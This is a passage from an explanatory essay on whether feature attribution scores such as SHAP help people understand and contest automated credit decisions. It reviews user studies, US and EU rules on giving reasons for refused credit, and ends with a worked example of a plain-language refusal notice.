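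The interviewers also asked what would happen if one of Alex's values increased. SHAP scores don't show this, but four of the nine participants worked out an answer from the sign and size of the score. One said of the features with negative scores that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Three used the signs to advise Alex how to reach a score of 50.

Other types of explanation led to different mistakes. Seven participants assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most for Alex's score of 31. All nine judged importance from curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. A steep curve shows that the score is sensitive to a feature, but not how much the feature contributed to the current score.

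Showing all the explanations side by side didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to settle on the display they liked best and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chat program that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either. One participant found it "very confusing" that a global ranking differed from Alex's.

Xuan and colleagues concluded that people also need to be told why the chart in front of them can't answer their question. They built a chat program that compares each question with a list of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the program explains why and then shows one that can.

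They tested this program online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP scores and half the curves. Each group was divided again into people who had only the explanation with a short note, people whose chat program explained its limits, and people who had the full program. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat program. Six of the questions had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the percentages of correct answers for SHAP scores:

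| Help before the test | Questions the scores could answer | Questions they could not |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 67.6 | 28.7 |
| A chat program that explains the limits | 79.2 | 49.7 |
| A chat program that also shows a suitable explanation | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Without a chat program, people recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions that could not be answered from the scores. With the full program, people recognised about two thirds. For the curves, the share rose from 16.4 to 60.6 per cent.

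Some of the improvement may come from practice. The people with a chat program had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and they spent about six minutes longer on the study. They may also have learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. But they also did better on the questions that could be answered from the scores, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. The test came right after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

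People were poor judges of how well they understood the explanations. All three groups found them about equally easy to understand, but their test results differed widely. About 77 per cent of the questions people typed into the chat programs went beyond the explanation on the screen. When the explanation gave SHAP scores, the most common of these questions were about what the applicant could change.

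### Do the scores improve decisions?

Even a reader who understands the scores may not make better decisions with them. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people recruited online to do a developer's task, using explanations from two models to choose which would be more accurate in practice. Both models predicted Airbnb prices in New York, but one had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model did worse.

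Some participants saw SHAP scores. Others saw the weights of simple linear models (ridge or lasso regression), and a control group saw random numbers in the same type of bar chart. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Explanation | 19 numeric features | With 8 more features, mostly yes-or-no columns |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
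| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

In the version with more features, people who saw random numbers, which contain no information about the models, were still right 60.2 per cent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which gave the right answer in six of the ten comparisons. Without this control group, SHAP's 69.5 per cent would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing. The gain over random numbers was 9 points, and only 3 in the version with fewer features. The participants were novices, and a developer who knows the data might learn more from the scores.

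*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested people on a task closer to the loan officer's. Participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map or three similar photographs from the training data. The researchers used the answers of 320 people, half of whom judged everyday images and half dog breeds. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool the network.

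| Shown besides the label and confidence | Everyday images: correct answers (%) | Dog breeds: correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Heat map from extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the network's answer. On everyday images, the three kinds of map gave comparable results, and showing people similar photographs helped them more than showing them Grad-CAM maps. On images of dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar photographs than without either.

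Heat maps look more useful if the altered photographs are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice. For everyday images, people were then right 84.8 per cent of the time when shown only the network's confidence and up to 88.8 per cent with a map as well. The map of the most noticeable object also helped, even though a different network had produced it without any information about the one being judged. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object rather than from showing how the network reached its answer. For dog breeds, a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was more accurate than people, with or without heat maps.

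Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic measures of heat-map quality, which check whether the map highlights the area a person has marked as the object. These measures predicted people's accuracy poorly. A developer who relies on such a measure may therefore choose a heat-map method that doesn't help its users.

Neither experiment tested doctors or loan officers on their own cases. The results give a lender reason to run its own trial before giving attribution scores to its staff. Loan officers could judge past applications with known outcomes, with some seeing only the risk score and others also seeing an explanation. A third group should see a chart of made-up attribution scores, because of the result with random numbers.

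### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The law in many places entitles people to reasons whether or not those reasons improve anyone's decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a lender must name the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored.

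A notice can satisfy these rules and still tell the applicant very little. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The lender must also name a factor even when its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, such as the age of the applicant's car. It couldn't leave out the kind of odd-looking reason that puzzled the child-welfare screeners.

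For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

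These methods suit a scorecard in which every factor has its own points. The loan formula also has its joint term to divide, for which the lender could use Shapley values. The comparison group can then change the reasons completely. Suppose the lender refuses everyone above 70, and compare the applicant with two people who both score exactly 70:

| Person who only just passed | Late payments | Renter | Income | Reasons in the notice |
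|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 late payment, rents, income 30 | +15 | 0 | 0 | Late payments |
| 2 late payments, doesn't rent, income 40 | 0 | +10 | +5 | Renting, income |

If most people who only just pass resemble the person in the last row, the notice would leave out late payments, even though the applicant would have scored 55 without them. This omission is hard to reconcile with another rule in the commentary, that a lender may not leave out any principal reason. A lender should check the reasons against several comparison groups and be suspicious if a factor disappears from the list even though changing it alone would reverse the refusal.

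The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes with a score of 68, but a loan officer then refuses the loan because of an unstable work history, the notice must name the work history. The attributions for that score would be the wrong reasons, even if accurate. If the lender automatically refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy.

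The CFPB's guidance on AI has changed several times, but the duty to give reasons is part of the regulation itself. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) addressed complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025. In guidance it has since archived, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist that didn't accurately describe why they had refused the applicant. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that a new circular from May 2026 requires lenders to give specific reasons even if they use models that nobody can interpret.

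Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The main amendments listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the notices.

Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Banks there must then disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. The data shown to the loan applicant would include "late payments: 2", which is the line to check first.

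### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision, because the regulation mentions one only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

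The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because people need it to contest the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must address the individual case and include how different data could have affected the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

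Printing the loan formula would therefore not be enough for the lender. The list of 25, 5 and 5 relates to the applicant's case but doesn't show how different data would have changed the result. The lender would have to add, for example, that one late payment instead of two would have given a score of 70. The Court didn't prescribe Shapley values or any other method, so the lender could explain the decision without attribution scores.

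This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output. An affected person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For a loan, those elements would include the limit of 70 and anything a loan officer considered, neither of which appears among the attribution scores.

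It is uncertain whether an applicant can already use Article 86 in December 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that include credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of high-risk systems in one of the postponed sections.

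The right under the GDPR already applies. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were not yet law in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Can the scores show that a refusal was wrong?

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether legal experts considered common explanations good enough for the GDPR. The researchers designed the study before the Court's ruling. Nine experts answered a questionnaire about two refused loan applications, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. All the experts saw a global SHAP chart, and each also saw two of three kinds of local explanation: SHAP scores, counterfactual examples and rules.

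The experts had a low opinion of the global chart because it contained nothing about the individual customer. One suspected that it was misleading, since moving money from savings to a current account wouldn't make approval more likely. About as many experts found the local SHAP scores clear as unclear, and a small majority thought the scores gave too little information about the reasons for the decision. The experts were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the scores to contest the decision, but largely agreed that they were inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

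Nine experts are too few to represent the legal profession, and State and colleagues don't claim that they do. Some of the experts' criticism was about the display. They saw two SHAP plots for each decision, and one expert thought plain text "would probably be more intelligible". Better wording would help, but it wouldn't make the scores suitable for checking whether the decision was lawful.

This is because attribution scores describe how the model reached its result, not whether it should have. The experts gave much the same answers about both cases, although the model had correctly predicted that the customer was a high risk in one and was mistaken in the other. Likewise, the loan applicant's scores would be 25, 5 and 5 whether or not this person would have repaid. A single explanation also cannot show discrimination. To find out whether the 5 points for renting put some group at a disadvantage,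 an auditor has to compare many applicants and their repayment records.

Some of the experts replied that an explanation can be useful without proving anything. One said that customers would "know where to further inquire" and could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. This argument is convincing for errors in the data. If the applicant paid late only once, the line "late payments: 2" reveals the mistake, and correcting it lowers the score to 70, which is low enough to pass. But the applicant finds the mistake from the feature value, and could do so just as well without the +25.

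The experts were slightly more positive about the counterfactual examples. A small majority thought them suitable for contesting a decision, though again not for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One expert called them "great to make a customer happy" but couldn't see how anybody would use them to assess the risk of discrimination. If a customer challenges a decision as unfair, the lender therefore has to provide other evidence, such as error rates for different groups and its reasons for using each feature.

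### A notice for the loan applicant

Applicants will probably want to know what would happen with one fewer late payment, and they can't work that out from "late payments: 25 points". For this applicant, the score would fall by 15, to 70, and the applicant would pass. Dividing the 25 points by two would wrongly suggest a fall of 12.5, to 72.5, which is still above the limit. The attribution averages over cases with and without renting, but this applicant rents, so each late payment counts for 15 points.

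| Change | New risk score | Actual drop | Drop a reader might expect from the scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 late payment instead of 2 | 70 | 15 | 12.5 | Pass |
| No late payments | 55 | 30 | 25 | Pass |
| Doesn't rent | 75 | 10 | 5 | Refusal |
| Income of 40 thousand | 80 | 5 | 5 | Refusal |
| Doesn't rent and has an income of 40 thousand | 70 | 15 | 10 | Pass |

The actual drops come from running the model again, so the lender doesn't need any attribution method to calculate them. It can put the useful ones in the notice and leave out the points:

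> We have refused your loan application because our computer model gave you a risk score of 85, and we refuse applications that score above 70. The main reason for your score is that you paid 2 bills more than 30 days late in the past two years. Renting your home and having a yearly income of 30 thousand before tax also raised it. With 1 late payment instead of 2, your score would have been 70, and you would have passed. You would also have passed with an income of 60 thousand. If you did not rent but everything else stayed the same, your score would have been 75, which is still too high. These examples show how our model calculates the score, but we cannot promise to approve a future application, because our model or your other details may change. If any of this information is wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can contact our loans team, and a member of staff will look at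 your case again.

The notice names the lender as the one that refused the loan, and makes no claim about whether the applicant would repay.

An applicant can't undo a late payment, but it drops out of the count after two years. The lender could therefore add the date when the older of the two late payments will drop out. If nothing else has changed by then, the applicant will score 70.

In the United States, the lender could legally leave out everything after the reasons, but would have to add the standard statement on equal credit opportunity. If it had used a credit report, it would also have to disclose that, any credit score it used, and the main factors behind the score. In the EU, the examples of different data provide much of what the Court asked for, and the last paragraph covers the applicant's rights to human review and to contest the decision.

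A loan officer could receive the same notice with the attribution scores and a form for trying out other values. The lender should keep the exact inputs, the model version and the reference with every notice, so that a developer can reproduce the 85 if the applicant complains a year later.

Before sending the notice to applicants, the lender should test it on people who haven't seen the formula. The test should include questions the notice answers, such as what the score would be with one late payment, and questions it doesn't, such as whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay, or whether late payments matter most for everybody. "Cannot tell" should be an answer option, as in the study by Xuan and colleagues. If many people choose a different option for the questions the notice doesn't answer, the lender should add a sentence about what they got wrong and test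 the notice again.
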